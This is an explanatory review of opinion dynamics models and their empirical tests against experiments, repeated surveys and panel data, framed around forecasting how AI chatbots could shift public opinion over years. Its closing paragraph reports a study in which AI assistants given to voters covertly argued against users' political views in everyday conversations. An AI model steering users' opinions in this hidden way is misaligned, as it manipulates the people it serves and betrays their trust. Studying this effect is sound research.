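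The 2026 paper studied tens of thousands of Reddit users who discussed US politics in 2018 and measured the range between the lowest and highest opinions among each user's contacts. The median range was about 0.3, but varied widely between users. Someone who rarely meets distant opinions might still respond to them, so it would be a mistake to use this figure as a confidence bound. Ranges can also be narrow because people have few contacts. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, two contacts picked at random would typically be about 0.29 apart.

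### Questions with a right answer

On factual questions, a large disagreement gives people a reason to doubt the source or themselves. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013), 59 people answered 15 general-knowledge questions. They could revise their answers after seeing another person's estimate and confidence. They kept their estimate 53% of the time, compromised 43% of the time and adopted the other person's estimate 4% of the time.

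People influenced each other most when their estimates were moderately far apart. When the two estimates were close, people usually kept their own and often became more confident. Influence weakened when the estimates were very far apart, but most people still compromised if the other person was much more confident. This pattern is closer to a gradual version of bounded confidence than to a strict cutoff.

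*Opinion Formation by Social Influence* (Chacoma and Zanette, 2015) reports a similar experiment with 85 Argentine students and 20 questions, but found no such effect of distance. More than half of the answers again stayed the same. The difference in confidence between the participant and the source largely determined whether participants kept their answer, compromised or adopted the source's. Only 3.9% of responses moved away from the source's answer or overshot it.

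The design may have hidden an effect of distance. Chacoma and Zanette generated every source's answer within 20% of the truth, so the students farthest from the source were the most wrong. If students who were badly wrong were more willing to change their minds, this willingness could have cancelled out a tendency to ignore distant answers.

*Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (Adams, White and Araujo, 2022) separated distance from trust more cleanly, using an online game in which 257 players looked for a hidden dot in 3,760 rounds. A blue circle represented the player's own opinion and had an 80% chance of containing the dot. A red circle represented a rumour, and players were told whether it was 20%, 50% or 80% reliable. They then drew their own circle.

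Adams and colleagues compared the results with a Bayesian model in which a large disagreement is evidence that the source is unreliable. When the circles overlapped substantially and the rumour was at least 50% reliable, players' shifts followed the model's predictions on average, though individual responses varied a lot. When the circles were far apart, the model predicted that players would ignore the rumour. Instead, when the rumour was 80% reliable, players moved 44% of the way to it on average, and their responses clustered around three choices: ignoring it, compromising and adopting it.

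Unreliable rumours also repelled players more often when they were nearby, whereas models that tie repulsion to distance predict the opposite. With a 20% reliable rumour, players moved more than 5 pixels away from it in 33% of rounds when the circles overlapped, but in only 13% when they were far apart. Adams and colleagues suggest that players thought an unreliable rumour nearby made their own circle less likely to be right. Players had no personal stake in the dot's location, so the game is a better test of how people handle evidence than of how they defend political views.

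### Rules derived from experimental data

Moussaïd and colleagues built an update rule, in the form of a decision tree, directly from what their participants did. A simulated person checks how far away the other estimate is, compares confidence levels, and then keeps their own estimate, compromises, or adopts the other one. In a simulation of 52 people over 300 rounds, groups gathered around either a very confident individual or a cluster of similar opinions, and confident experts had to make up about 15% of a group to counteract a large uninformed majority. The experiment measured only one response to one source per question, so the simulation's results depend on the untested assumption that people keep using the same tree from round to round.

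In *A data-informed bounded-confidence opinion dynamics model*, Edmonds (2021) based the opinion changes of simulated people on the Groningen data. Edmonds notes that those data show influence even between people with very different opinions, which contradicts a core assumption of bounded confidence models. Users can switch the confidence bound back on to compare results with and without it.

Carpentras, Maher and colleagues (2022), in *Deriving an Opinion Dynamics Model from Experimental Data*, had participants say whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement and how strongly, from 1 to 10, before and after seeing a partner's answer. The partner's influence was statistically significant but very weak. Three other effects stood out:

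- Simply asking people for their opinion was enough to shift it, at least on unfamiliar topics.
- About 4% of the time, people switched sides but kept the same level of certainty.
- People with extreme opinions changed much less than people with neutral ones.

The switches could easily be mistaken for social influence. Suppose that answers run from −10 to 10 and that 4% of people, regardless of how strong their opinion is, switch at random to the equally strong answer on the other side. People at 8 then move an average of 0.64 points toward the other side, and people at 2 move an average of 0.16 points. If each person's partner holds the exact opposite view, the average shift is 4% of the gap between them in both cases. An averaging rule with a weight of 0.04 would predict the same shifts, even though no one's partner influenced them.

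Carpentras and colleagues built a model from these effects, and it produced polarisation and lasting diversity of opinion without a confidence bound. But when Moor-Smith and Carpentras tested an experimentally derived rule on real surveys, they found that realistic patterns don't guarantee accurate forecasts.

### Exchanging arguments

People usually exchange reasons as well as positions. In argument-based models, an opinion is the balance of the arguments a person holds. Suppose two women each hold two arguments for rent caps and none against, but their arguments are different. If they share them, each ends up with four arguments in favour and a more extreme opinion. Averaging models can't produce this shift, because the women started with the same opinion.

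A population can split into two extreme camps if people mostly talk to others who share their views, even if nobody shifts away from opposing views. Starnini and colleagues report that Mäs and Flache tested this idea in a 2013 experiment that compared exchanges of opinions, arguments or both. Mäs and Flache found that exchanging arguments could explain polarisation without this shift away from opposing views, known as negative influence.

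People may also judge arguments by whether they fit what they already think. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* reports an experiment in which 1,078 people in Germany rated six ways of generating electricity, such as coal and wind power. Each person then read seven arguments for and seven against one of them, and rated it again. If people accepted arguments without bias, a balanced set should move everyone toward the middle. Banisch and Shamon could predict the changes better for all six technologies when they assumed some bias toward arguments that fit a person's existing opinion.

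Under this rule, someone who favours wind power may come to favour it more after reading a balanced set of arguments, because she accepts more of the arguments for it than against it. An observer could mistake this for repulsion from the opposing arguments. In Banisch and Shamon's simulations, a steady supply of balanced arguments could increase polarisation when the bias was strong, but the bias they estimated from the experiment was moderate. They measured opinions again only shortly after people read the arguments, and they acknowledge that other models might fit the data equally well.

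### Backlash against information

Backlash is a change of opinion away from the view that new information supports. A well-known 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper seemed to show something similar, because students who read mixed evidence on the death penalty reported becoming more committed to the side they already favoured.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for backlash in three randomised experiments in the US. The gun control experiment had 2,122 participants, about two-thirds of whom saw evidence for or against gun control. In the other two, they showed 1,170 people videos about the minimum wage and gave 683 people research reports on the death penalty. They estimated the effects separately for people who started on different sides. Of 24 estimated effects, 23 went in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically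 significant.

In the death penalty experiment, going from two reports against deterrence to two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. The gun control study was a hard test because it took place soon after a mass shooting in Orlando. Most of its effects were close to zero, so it is better evidence that backlash was small than that people were open to persuasion.

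An average can also hide backlash among a few people. If 90% of people move 5 points toward the evidence and 10% move 10 points away, the average shift is still 3.5 points toward it. Guess and Coppock acknowledge this. They checked whether the information spread opinions out, as backlash among a minority would, and found that it mostly didn't. Some combinations of minimum wage videos did increase the spread, but that would also happen if everyone moved toward the evidence by different amounts.

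Other evidence also suggests that backlash is uncommon. Guess and Coppock cite a 2010 study by Nyhan and Reifler in which corrections of false claims backfired. But they also cite a later project by Wood and Porter that ran 36 versions of the design and found a backfire in only one.

### Group labels and political conflict

Defenders of repulsion can reply that it depends on group identity, which these experiments removed. In Groningen, students saw anonymous opinions and could assume the source was a fellow student. Takács and colleagues accept that group identity might trigger the rejection they didn't find. Guess and Coppock likewise distinguish their results from research on party cues, where learning which party supports a policy can move the two parties' voters in opposite directions.

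Takács and colleagues point out that some earlier experiments with group labels showed people an opposing group's views together with more extreme views from their own group. Participants moved away from the opposing group, but they may have done so only because they were moving toward their own.

Keijzer and colleagues tested whether people ignore or reject distant opinions in experiments with Dutch Facebook users recruited for their interest in politics. In the first experiment, participants read arguments about development aid and corporate tax deals. The fitted curve turned negative, indicating a shift away from the argument, only when opinions were more than about 80% of the scale apart. Even this evidence of rejection is weak, because the model with a distance effect predicted responses left out of the fitting no better than the model without one.

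The wording of the arguments had a clearer effect. Some versions appealed to fairness and preventing harm, values that earlier research associates with the left. The model predicted that the most right-wing participants would move away from these versions, no matter how close the argument was to their own opinion. A week later, wording no longer helped explain opinion change among the participants who answered again.

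In a second experiment, participants read short posts by real people from the first one, along with the party each writer supported. Their opinions changed no more than those of a control group that read nothing on the topic. Seeing a party label therefore wasn't enough to reliably make people reject an opinion, although Dutch participants reading a stranger's post may react less strongly than Americans during an election campaign. Keijzer and colleagues cite studies of US partisans, including a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, that found people's opinions moving further apart.

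If rejection depends on which side a source seems to be on, a model that bases it on the distance between opinions will predict rejection in the wrong cases. Two chatbots could give the same answer about rent caps and still have opposite effects on the same user if she associates one of them with a politician she dislikes. The experiments in Groningen and the Netherlands can't show how often that happens, because their sources were all people or texts that participants could assume people had written.

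## Testing population forecasts on repeated surveys

Since 2002, interviewers for the European Social Survey have asked people in more than 30 countries many of the same questions every two years. The survey is a *repeated cross-section*, meaning that each round has different respondents. It shows how the distribution of opinions in a country changes over time, which is what a population forecast has to predict, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

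Modellers rarely test their predictions against repeated surveys. Carpentras (2025) notes in *Mass Validation of Opinion Dynamics Models* that even with more "realistic" models, researchers have often only calibrated them or tested them against a single point in time.

### Four models and six survey questions

Moor-Smith and Carpentras used the European Social Survey to test four models. Two were the Deffuant and Hegselmann-Krause versions of bounded confidence. The third was the rule that Carpentras and colleagues derived from their experiment on agreement and certainty. In the fourth, which Duggins published in 2017, simulated people hear only those within a certain radius of them on a map, and each has their own levels of intolerance, susceptibility and conformity.

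They kept the 11 countries that had followed the standard procedure in all eleven rounds, and rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. Most answers barely changed between rounds, so they kept only the questions where a no-change forecast would have made errors totaling at least 0.3 over the ten steps from one round to the next. That is an average error of at least 0.03 per step, or 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Most of these questions were political.

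They chose six: trust in other people in Hungary, happiness and religiosity in Portugal, attitudes to immigration in the UK, trust in the United Nations in Slovenia, and satisfaction with democracy in Finland. For each, they searched for the parameter values that gave the smallest error in the early rounds, then used those values to predict the later rounds.

The scores clustered around zero for all six questions, and no model consistently beat the no-change forecast. The search had mostly chosen parameter values that kept opinions from changing, so the models copied the previous round. It can do this by shrinking the confidence bound, by cutting the number of encounters to almost zero or, in the Duggins model, by shrinking the radius within which people hear each other.

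### Why freezing is informative

The search generally found that no social influence at all worked best, although it could have chosen a small amount. For the Deffuant model, the reason is mathematical, since the model never changes a population's average opinion.

Suppose half of a population is at 0.4 and half at 0.6, and everyone moves up by 0.04 before the next round. The no-change forecast has an error of 0.04. If the Deffuant model pulls the two halves to 0.45 and 0.55, its error is 0.05, and if it brings everyone to 0.5, its error is 0.10. The model keeps the average at 0.5, while the real average rises to 0.54. Because the error is always at least as large as the difference between these averages, no amount of influence can make the model more accurate than the no-change forecast.

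The Deffuant model can beat the no-change forecast only if people's opinions converge, overall or in clusters. Freezing therefore suggests that in these countries the average opinion shifted, or opinions spread out, more than they converged.

Noise can also cause freezing. When Moor-Smith and Carpentras added increasing noise to synthetic data, the search moved toward frozen settings even though the model had the right rule. They think noise is not the main explanation for the real survey results, because the models could recover their own rules from synthetic data in which opinions moved as much as in the six survey questions. They write that real opinion change appears "completely incompatible" with the four models.

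That conclusion is too strong, because the synthetic data in that comparison had no added noise, whereas surveys have sampling error. Even if opinions in a country hadn't changed, two samples of 1,500 people would typically differ by about 0.01 on this measure. Over ten steps, these differences would add up to about 0.1, a third of the total that Moor-Smith and Carpentras required.

### What the test leaves out

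The makeup of the population also changes between rounds. Suppose 3% of adults die or emigrate between rounds, and the people who replace them hold opinions 0.2 higher on average. The national average then rises by 0.006 per round, or 0.06 over ten rounds, without anyone changing their mind. People's changes can also cancel out. If everyone at 0.4 swaps opinions with someone at 0.6, the distribution stays the same and the frozen model gets a perfect score. The failure of these models therefore doesn't show that people have no influence on each other.

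Moor-Smith and Carpentras didn't test the DeGroot or Friedkin-Johnsen rules. DeGroot averaging can change a population's average opinion if some people have more influence than others, but to predict the change, a forecaster would need to know who those people are and what they think. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule can also leave every opinion unchanged, if everyone's stubbornness is set to 1.

The result for the Duggins model is weaker evidence than the others because the model's built-in randomness usually made it less accurate than the no-change forecast, even on data it had generated itself.

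None of the four models includes outside events, although the survey rounds span the 2008 financial crisis, the Brexit referendum and the COVID-19 pandemic. Choosing the questions whose answers changed most may have increased the forecast error from this omission, since a large shift in a national average is probably caused more by events than by conversations.

### Concern about immigration in Spain

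Vargas-Pérez, Giráldez-Cru and Cordón (2025) tested the Friedkin-Johnsen rule in *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions*, and its simulated opinions also nearly stopped changing. They used a monthly Spanish survey that asks people to name the country's three main problems, and tried to reproduce the share who named immigration in 15 surveys between January 2023 and April 2024. They created a simulated person for each of the 3,961 respondents to the first survey and connected them in an artificial network. The models' parameters could change every month.

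Even with this freedom, the best version of the Deffuant model had a confidence bound close to zero in every month. The best version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model had a stubbornness of 0.9 throughout, the highest value the researchers allowed. Both models predicted an almost flat line. The average error was about 36% of the real share for the Deffuant model and between 36% and 71% for the Friedkin-Johnsen model, depending on how strong an opinion had to be to count as concern.

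A third model, which adds repulsion to bounded confidence, reduced the error to 7%. Vargas-Pérez and colleagues conclude that only a model with both "rational" and "emotional" mechanisms can explain the swings in concern. But this model had 45 adjustable parameters to fit 15 data points, and they held back no later months to test it.

The fitted values also changed abruptly. In the June 2023 fit, people were repelled by opinions more than 0.54 away from their own. In July the limit was 1.00, which means no repulsion, and by September it was 0.50. Someone forecasting May 2024 would first have to guess that month's values. The Groningen experiments also found little sign of the repulsion the model relies on.

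A simpler explanation is that immigration was in the news more in some months than in others. Respondents could name only three problems, so the share naming immigration could fall just because people had become more worried about something else.

### Transitions in the World Values Survey

Devia and Giordano (2022), in *A framework to analyze opinion formation models*, asked whether models can produce the kinds of change that happen in real populations. They used answers to 30 questions in 25 countries from the World Values Survey waves of about 2010, 2015 and 2020. Not every country asked every question, so each wave provided 675 opinion distributions on a ten-point scale. They sorted these into five categories:

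- perfect consensus, where more than half of people give the same answer;
- consensus, where more than half give nearly the same answer;
- polarisation, where more than half belong to two groups that are far apart;
- clustering, where more than half belong to two or more groups that needn't be far apart;
- dissensus, where answers are spread out.

About 45% of the distributions changed category between the first two waves, and 44% between the last two. Distributions could move from any category to any other, but the number in each category stayed about the same. Dissensus was always the most common category and polarisation the least common.

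Devia and Giordano then started six models from the real answers in one wave and compared the results with the answers in the next. One was the DeGroot rule, which they call French-DeGroot. In the weighted-median model, a person adopts the middle opinion among those she hears instead of the average. If she heard opinions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 with equal weights, she would move to 0.3, whereas the average is 0.47. With the settings they used, the quantum game model is the Deffuant rule with people meeting halfway between their opinions.

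The table converts their confidence bounds to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Typical prediction |
|---|---|
| French-DeGroot | Perfect consensus almost every time |
| Weighted median | Nearly every kind of transition, but too much perfect consensus |
| Bounded confidence, bound 0.05 | No change |
| Bounded confidence, bound 0.15 | Mostly perfect consensus, with some polarisation and clustering |
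| Bounded confidence, bound 0.35 | Perfect consensus every time |
| Quantum game | A tendency toward consensus, with some clustering |

The model with a bound of 0.05 predicts no change, because neighbouring answers on a ten-point scale are more than 0.05 apart. It still predicts the right category about 55% of the time, since 55% of distributions stayed in their category. The model with a bound of 0.35 always predicts perfect consensus, which was less common than dissensus in every wave, so it must be right less than half the time.

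This comparison is more lenient than a forecast because it requires only the right category, but it is also harsher because Devia and Giordano didn't calibrate the models, and better parameters might have improved the results. The cut-offs also exaggerate real change, since a country can leave the perfect consensus category when the share giving the most popular answer falls from 51% to 49%. However, this doesn't fully explain the models' large bias toward consensus. Devia and Giordano suggest that the Friedkin-Johnsen rule could reduce the bias, but they didn't test it and warn that its extra parameters are extremely hard to estimate in large populations.

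### A model that fits snapshots

In *Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions*, Gestefeld and Lorenz (2023) had much more success with the European Social Survey. They simulated people who meet in random pairs, sometimes change their opinions for reasons of their own, and are less open to opinions that conflict with theirs. This last feature, motivated cognition, is a more general form of bounded confidence. They compared the simulated distributions with 1,235 real ones from answers to seven questions about trust in institutions, across different countries and years.

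The model reproduced most of these distributions closely, and motivated cognition was crucial to the fit. It reproduced extreme and neutral attitudes least well. Gestefeld and Lorenz also calibrated it on yearly changes in individuals' trust in government, using a Swiss survey that follows the same people.

The 1,235 matches, like Banisch and Shamon's close match for opinions on electricity generation, are fits to opinions at a single point in time, so they don't show that the model can predict the next distribution. If one set of parameters fits Finland in 2010 and another fits it in 2012, a forecaster still needs a way to choose the parameters for 2014. This is how models of pairwise influence can do so well on one test with the European Social Survey and so badly on another.

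### Predicting opinion on VKontakte

Kozitsin (2022), in *A general framework to link theory and empirics in opinion formation models*, tracked about 1.6 million users of VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network, in February, July and December 2018. A machine-learning model estimated how much each user supported the Russian government, based on the public pages and famous people they followed.

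Kozitsin divided users into critics and supporters and measured how many switched sides between the first two snapshots. Among critics, 2.5% switched if their friends were critical on average, and 4.8% switched if their friends were supportive on average. Among supporters, 4.9% switched if their friends were supportive and 6.6% if their friends were critical. Much of the switching therefore happened among people whose friends already agreed with them on average. News or errors in estimating opinions could explain it. Influence may not explain all of the extra switching among people who disagreed with their friends. Kozitsin warns that influence is sometimes extremely hard to separate from people's choice of friends and from events that affect friends at the same time.

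Even the effect of the distance between a person's opinion and their friends' opinions is unclear. In a version with three groups, the share of critics who changed group rose from 4% when their friends were critical to 6% when they were neutral and 9% when they were supportive. But in *Formal models of opinion formation and their application to real data*, Kozitsin (2022) found that VKontakte users became less likely to move toward their friends' average opinion when it was too far from their own. The results may conflict because they measure change differently, since the first includes only changes large enough to move someone into another group.

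The population as a whole hardly changed. Critics made up 56.8% of users in February, 57.6% in July and 58.2% in December. A July forecast of no further change would have been wrong by 0.6 percentage points. Extending the trend from February to July, which requires no model of social influence, would have given 58.4%, an error of 0.2 points.

*Predicting public opinion dynamics with the SCARDO-model* (Kozitsin, 2024) tested a model of social influence on VKontakte data, calibrating it on two snapshots and predicting the third. The model was more accurate than extending the trend under some calibration methods and less accurate under others. Its typical error was at most one percentage point, but opinions moved so slowly that this is weak evidence that the model predicts well.

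The best evidence on predicting changes in opinion comes from a contest that Buzikov, Petelina and colleagues (2025) describe in *Forecasting the dynamics of public opinion based on longitudinal data*. Participants received the friendships of 1.65 million VKontakte users and their opinions in February and July, then forecast the distribution of opinions in December. The most accurate entry combined the trend with Abelson's model, a continuous-time relative of the DeGroot rule, and gave well-connected users more influence.

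This suggests that an averaging rule can improve a trend forecast. But the organisers picked the winner by its accuracy on the December data, so it needs to be tested on another period. A trend that holds for five months also may not last for ten years.

Averaging rules did worse on opinions that changed faster. *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) compared the DeGroot, Friedkin-Johnsen, Hegselmann-Krause and Deffuant models with online opinion about COVID-19 and an election. All four underestimated how much average opinion varied over time. The first two drifted toward consensus and the other two settled into clusters, while real opinion about COVID-19 kept fluctuating with policy changes and the news.

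*D-MODD* (2026) bases its model on measurements of how likely social media users with a given opinion are to change it, rather than choosing one of these rules in advance. This better describes how opinions move, but the measurements combine the effects of friends, news and everything else.

### Separating an AI effect from other causes

Prices, wars, scandals and a new generation of voters can change public opinion even if nobody persuades anybody else. Some modellers have started to include such causes. Lackner and colleagues (2025), for example, linked a model of opinion on climate policy to a simulated economy. A forecast in which AI is the only outside force leaves these causes out, as the models in these tests did.

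Suppose average support for rent caps rises from 0.50 to 0.54 in the first year that the chatbot fixed at 0.8 is popular. If a forecaster attributes the whole rise to the chatbot, the DeGroot rule implies that the public gives it a weight of 13% a year, and that support will reach 0.73 by the end of the tenth year. But the survey results would be exactly the same if a one-time jump in rents had caused three-quarters of the rise. In that case, the chatbot's weight is only 3.3%, and support will reach 0.61.

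To tell them apart, a researcher needs to compare people who face the same rents but differ in how much they use the chatbot, preferably because the researcher assigned access at random. A modest effect would be hard to detect from national surveys alone. If the chatbot moved average opinion by 0.01 between two rounds of the European Social Survey, that shift would be about as large as the difference sampling error alone typically produces, and at most a third of the average movement in the six questions Moor-Smith and Carpentras chose.

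## Using panel data to see whether changes of opinion last

Even if the chatbot caused the rise in support for rent caps from 0.50 to 0.54, a ten-year forecast depends on whether the people it persuaded keep their new opinion. *Panel data*, which researchers collect by asking the same people the same questions several times, can show this if there are at least three rounds, or waves, but a repeated cross-section can't.

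Suppose a woman rates rent caps from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for), answering 2 in the first wave and 4 in the second. She may have changed her mind for good, been swayed briefly by an article she read that morning, or misread the question. Two answers aren't enough to tell which happened, yet modellers use two-wave panels. For example, *Network-Normative Belief Updating in High-Dimensional Ideological Space* (2026) applies a new model of belief change to a UK panel whose two waves were about two days apart.

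### What a third answer adds

If her third answer is 4, the change seems to have lasted. If it is 2, the 4 seems to have reflected a passing mood or a mistake. One person's answers aren't conclusive either way, since 4 may be her usual answer and the first 2 may have been the mistake. The pattern across many people is more informative.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two accounts of how people arrive at their answers:

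Active updating: yᵢₜ = yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + vᵢₜ
Settled dispositions: yᵢₜ = Uᵢ + vᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is person i's answer in wave t, vᵢₜ is whatever has influenced her since the last wave, and Uᵢ is the usual answer she formed before the study began. Under active updating, each influence becomes part of the starting point for her next answer, whereas under settled dispositions it affects only one answer.

After a 2 and a 4, active updating predicts a 4. Settled dispositions predicts a 3, the average of the two, because both answers are equally good clues to her usual one. A single equation covers both accounts:

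E(yᵢ₃) = α + φβyᵢ₂ + (1 − φ)βyᵢ₁

E(yᵢ₃) is the expected third answer, and α is a constant shared by everyone. β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third, from 0 if people answer at random to nearly 1 if they are very consistent. The key parameter, φ, is the share of that prediction that comes from the second answer. It is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and rises toward 1 if people update.

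Take 100 people who all went from 2 to 4, and suppose that in the third wave each of them answers either 4 or 2. With α at 0 and β at 1, the results translate into φ like this:

| Number who answer 4 again | Average third answer | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

Half of the people keep their new answer even though nobody has really changed. Their usual answer is 4, and they happened to answer 2 in the first wave.

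### Results from the General Social Survey

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, using three panels of adults, each surveyed in three waves about two years apart between 2006 and 2014. For 75 questions they found no evidence of updating, meaning that a model with φ fixed at 0.5 did better than one that let φ vary, after a penalty for the extra parameter. Most estimates of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

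One question was whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three waves, 257 switched sides between the first two, and 147 of those kept their new answer in the third. If nobody had really changed their mind, about 129 would have kept it. Kiley and Vaisey conclude from the difference of 18 that less than 1% of the sample showed lasting change.

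That figure is too low, because the 129 includes half of any real converts. If 37 people changed for good and half of the other 220 also kept the new answer, the total keeping it would be 147. But 37 people are only 1.6% of the sample, on a question with more evidence of updating than three-quarters of the others. Kiley and Vaisey's estimates for the other questions are below 1% for most and no more than 5% for any, and they probably need a similar correction.

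The exceptions have a few things in common:

- All six questions on gay rights showed updating, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions and the issue was constantly in the news.
- Changes in party affiliation, churchgoing, drinking at bars and gun ownership were more likely to last than changes in private attitudes. New friends, a party registration or a gun in the house can all help to sustain a change.
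- Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of all. In the panel during which the president changed, φ was 0.95, but in a later panel with a single president it was 0.57. People were partly answering about a different government. Surveys on trust in AI chatbots have the same problem, since the chatbots change from year to year.

Age mattered for some questions. People over 30 showed no sign of lasting change in whether they were liberal or conservative. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?* (la Roi, van Alebeek and van der Meer, 2025) found that in the Netherlands, adults' trust in political institutions was settled, while secondary school students were still updating theirs. A forecast based on adults could therefore underestimate the effect of chatbots on teenagers.

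#### A second method

As Kiley and Vaisey point out, φ doesn't capture shifts in opinion that everyone shares, a limitation that matters for AI. If a chatbot made everyone slightly more favourable to rent caps, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ wouldn't change.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a method that can also detect shifts in the average answer. They fitted six models to each of 536 datasets, one for each question in each panel. Some models included lasting individual change, and some allowed the average answer to move. Settled dispositions fitted best in 71% of the datasets and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Active updating fitted best in every panel for only three questions, which asked about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar.

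An even stricter model, with no lasting change in any individual or in the average, fitted 83% of the datasets acceptably. This supports settled dispositions more strongly than the first study did, but it isn't independent evidence, because the 536 datasets come from the same 183 questions and respondents.

### When noise looks like stability

Measurement error pulls φ toward 0.5, because a misread question looks just like a change of mind that didn't last. To see how strong this pull can be, suppose that active updating is entirely right and every real change is permanent. Set the variance of people's true opinions in the first wave to 1. Let q be the variance that lasting changes add between waves, and s the variance of the noise in each answer. Then

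φ = (s + q + qs) / (2s + q + qs)

Without noise, φ is 1. If noise makes up a fifth of the variation in first answers (s = 0.25) and people's lasting changes between waves are typically 0.22 standard deviations (q = 0.05), φ falls to 0.56, in the range where most of the General Social Survey questions lie. With 2,000 respondents, Kiley and Vaisey's test would more often than not find no evidence of updating, even though nobody in this population ever reverts.

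So a φ near 0.5 shows that lasting changes are small compared with noise and passing moods, but a typical real change could still last.

Kiley and Vaisey's data can be used to check whether noise is hiding a lot of updating. They combined related questions, such as six on abortion, into scales. Averaging several questions cancels out some of the noise, so if noise were hiding permanent changes, φ should be higher for the scales. In the example above, averaging four questions with independent noise would raise φ from 0.56 to 0.65. In Kiley and Vaisey's results, the scales had a higher β than the single questions, but not a higher φ. That is a good reason to think that most changes in people's answers to these surveys are temporary.

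Three waves can also be enough to estimate the noise itself, given some assumptions. If every real change lasts and the noise in one wave is unrelated to the noise in the others, the variance of true opinions in the second wave is

cov(y₁, y₂) × cov(y₂, y₃) / cov(y₁, y₃)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two sets of answers move together. In the example this is 1 × 1.05 / 1 = 1.05. The second answers have a variance of 1.30, so the remaining 0.25 is noise.

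The correction depends on the changes in each wave being unrelated to those in the wave before. *Partisan Stability During Turbulent Times*, which examines three American panels, gives an example of how this can fail. If someone's life is changing in a way that affects her party loyalty, the effects may continue into the next wave. The correction also counts a real but short-lived change of mind as noise. That does little harm to a ten-year forecast, but it would matter for one of next week's election.

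Noise can also make opinions appear to change, as it may have in the Groningen experiments. People who gave an extreme answer by chance will usually look more moderate the next time, and a forecaster who surveyed them before and after they started using a chatbot could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had moderated their views. *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* reduces this problem by using a Dutch panel of about 13,000 people and up to 13 waves, since errors average out over many answers.

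### Longer panels

Another objection is that four years is too short to detect slow change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) analysed 428 measures from six panels in five countries, some of which had followed people for decades. His model let each person's usual answer rise or fall in a straight line over the years instead of staying fixed. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, report that this model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures, and that a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. Active updating, in which only the latest answer matters, fitted best for none.

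People do change, but by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average. Over the four years of a General Social Survey panel, that would be 0.03, which is very hard to detect. Shorter gaps between surveys make it even harder. *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture* (Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues, 2021) found lasting change on only four of 47 questions among about 400 Germans, but its waves were just two to three months apart.

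Edelmann and colleagues argue that asking how much people change is more useful than asking whether they do. They divided the systematic variation in answers to 609 questions into stable differences between people and lasting change within them. Lasting change accounted for a median of 9% of this variation across the questions, and never more than 26%. This share usually rose when they followed the same question for longer, as one would expect if change is slow.

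Lersch attributes lasting change to transitions such as starting a family or a new job, though Edelmann and colleagues note that he didn't measure these directly. Keskintürk (2024) measured such transitions in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, using four panels from Germany, Switzerland and the UK. He compared people who went through one of six transitions, including marriage, unemployment and retirement, with similar people who hadn't. The median effect on 40 measures of political opinion was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

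Of his 240 estimates, 43 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 12, so some of the effects are real. A few are sizeable. For instance, attitudes to immigration moved by 0.08 to 0.10 after people started their first job. But if marriage and unemployment barely change most political opinions, a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect that a chatbot will change them.

### Consequences for the update rules

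The Friedkin-Johnsen rule fits these results most naturally because each person's starting opinion corresponds to Uᵢ, and the person drifts back toward it once an influence stops. Rules with incomplete *retention* (the share of an opinion change that remains after a stated time) behave similarly. The DeGroot rule has no term for starting opinions, so a change shared by a whole group lasts indefinitely.

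Panel data don't rule out DeGroot, however, because a stable social circle can pull a person back to her earlier opinion just as a personal anchor would. Suppose a woman starts at 0.5 and her friends stay at 0.5. Under the DeGroot rule, she gives 90% of the weight to her own opinion and 10% to theirs. If an article lifts her to 0.60, her friends pull her back to 0.59 in the next round and to about 0.53 after ten. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, she follows the same path if she has a stubbornness of 0.1 and ignores her friends. Three waves of answers from her, or from a thousand people like her, would fit both rules equally well.

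The two models' predictions differ when her friends' opinions can also move. Suppose everyone gives a weight of 5% to the chatbot, whose opinion is fixed at 0.8, and divides the rest between themselves and their friends. In the DeGroot model, her friends no longer keep her opinion from moving, and the whole group ends at 0.80. With a stubbornness of 0.1, the group stops at 0.59.

Sociologists have a similar dispute about why adults' opinions are stable. Keskintürk describes one side as attributing the stability to early experience and the other to people's jobs, families and friends, which mostly stay the same. His results favour the first side, since people's opinions hardly change when these transitions disrupt their circumstances. But a popular chatbot would be a new influence on nearly everyone at once, unlike a new job, which changes one person's surroundings.

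### Panels that include AI

To apply this method to AI, researchers need to record people's AI use and opinions in at least three waves. Some of the infrastructure exists. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults about AI, all from a standing panel that it can survey again. One wave can't show whether anyone's opinions changed, though, and the opinions of people who choose to use chatbots heavily may have been changing for other reasons.

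*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) avoided the second problem by assigning chatbots at random. The researchers gave 3,160 US voters an AI assistant for everyday use. After four weeks, some of the assistants began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income whenever they could do so naturally in a conversation. Everyone answered a question about the policy each week.

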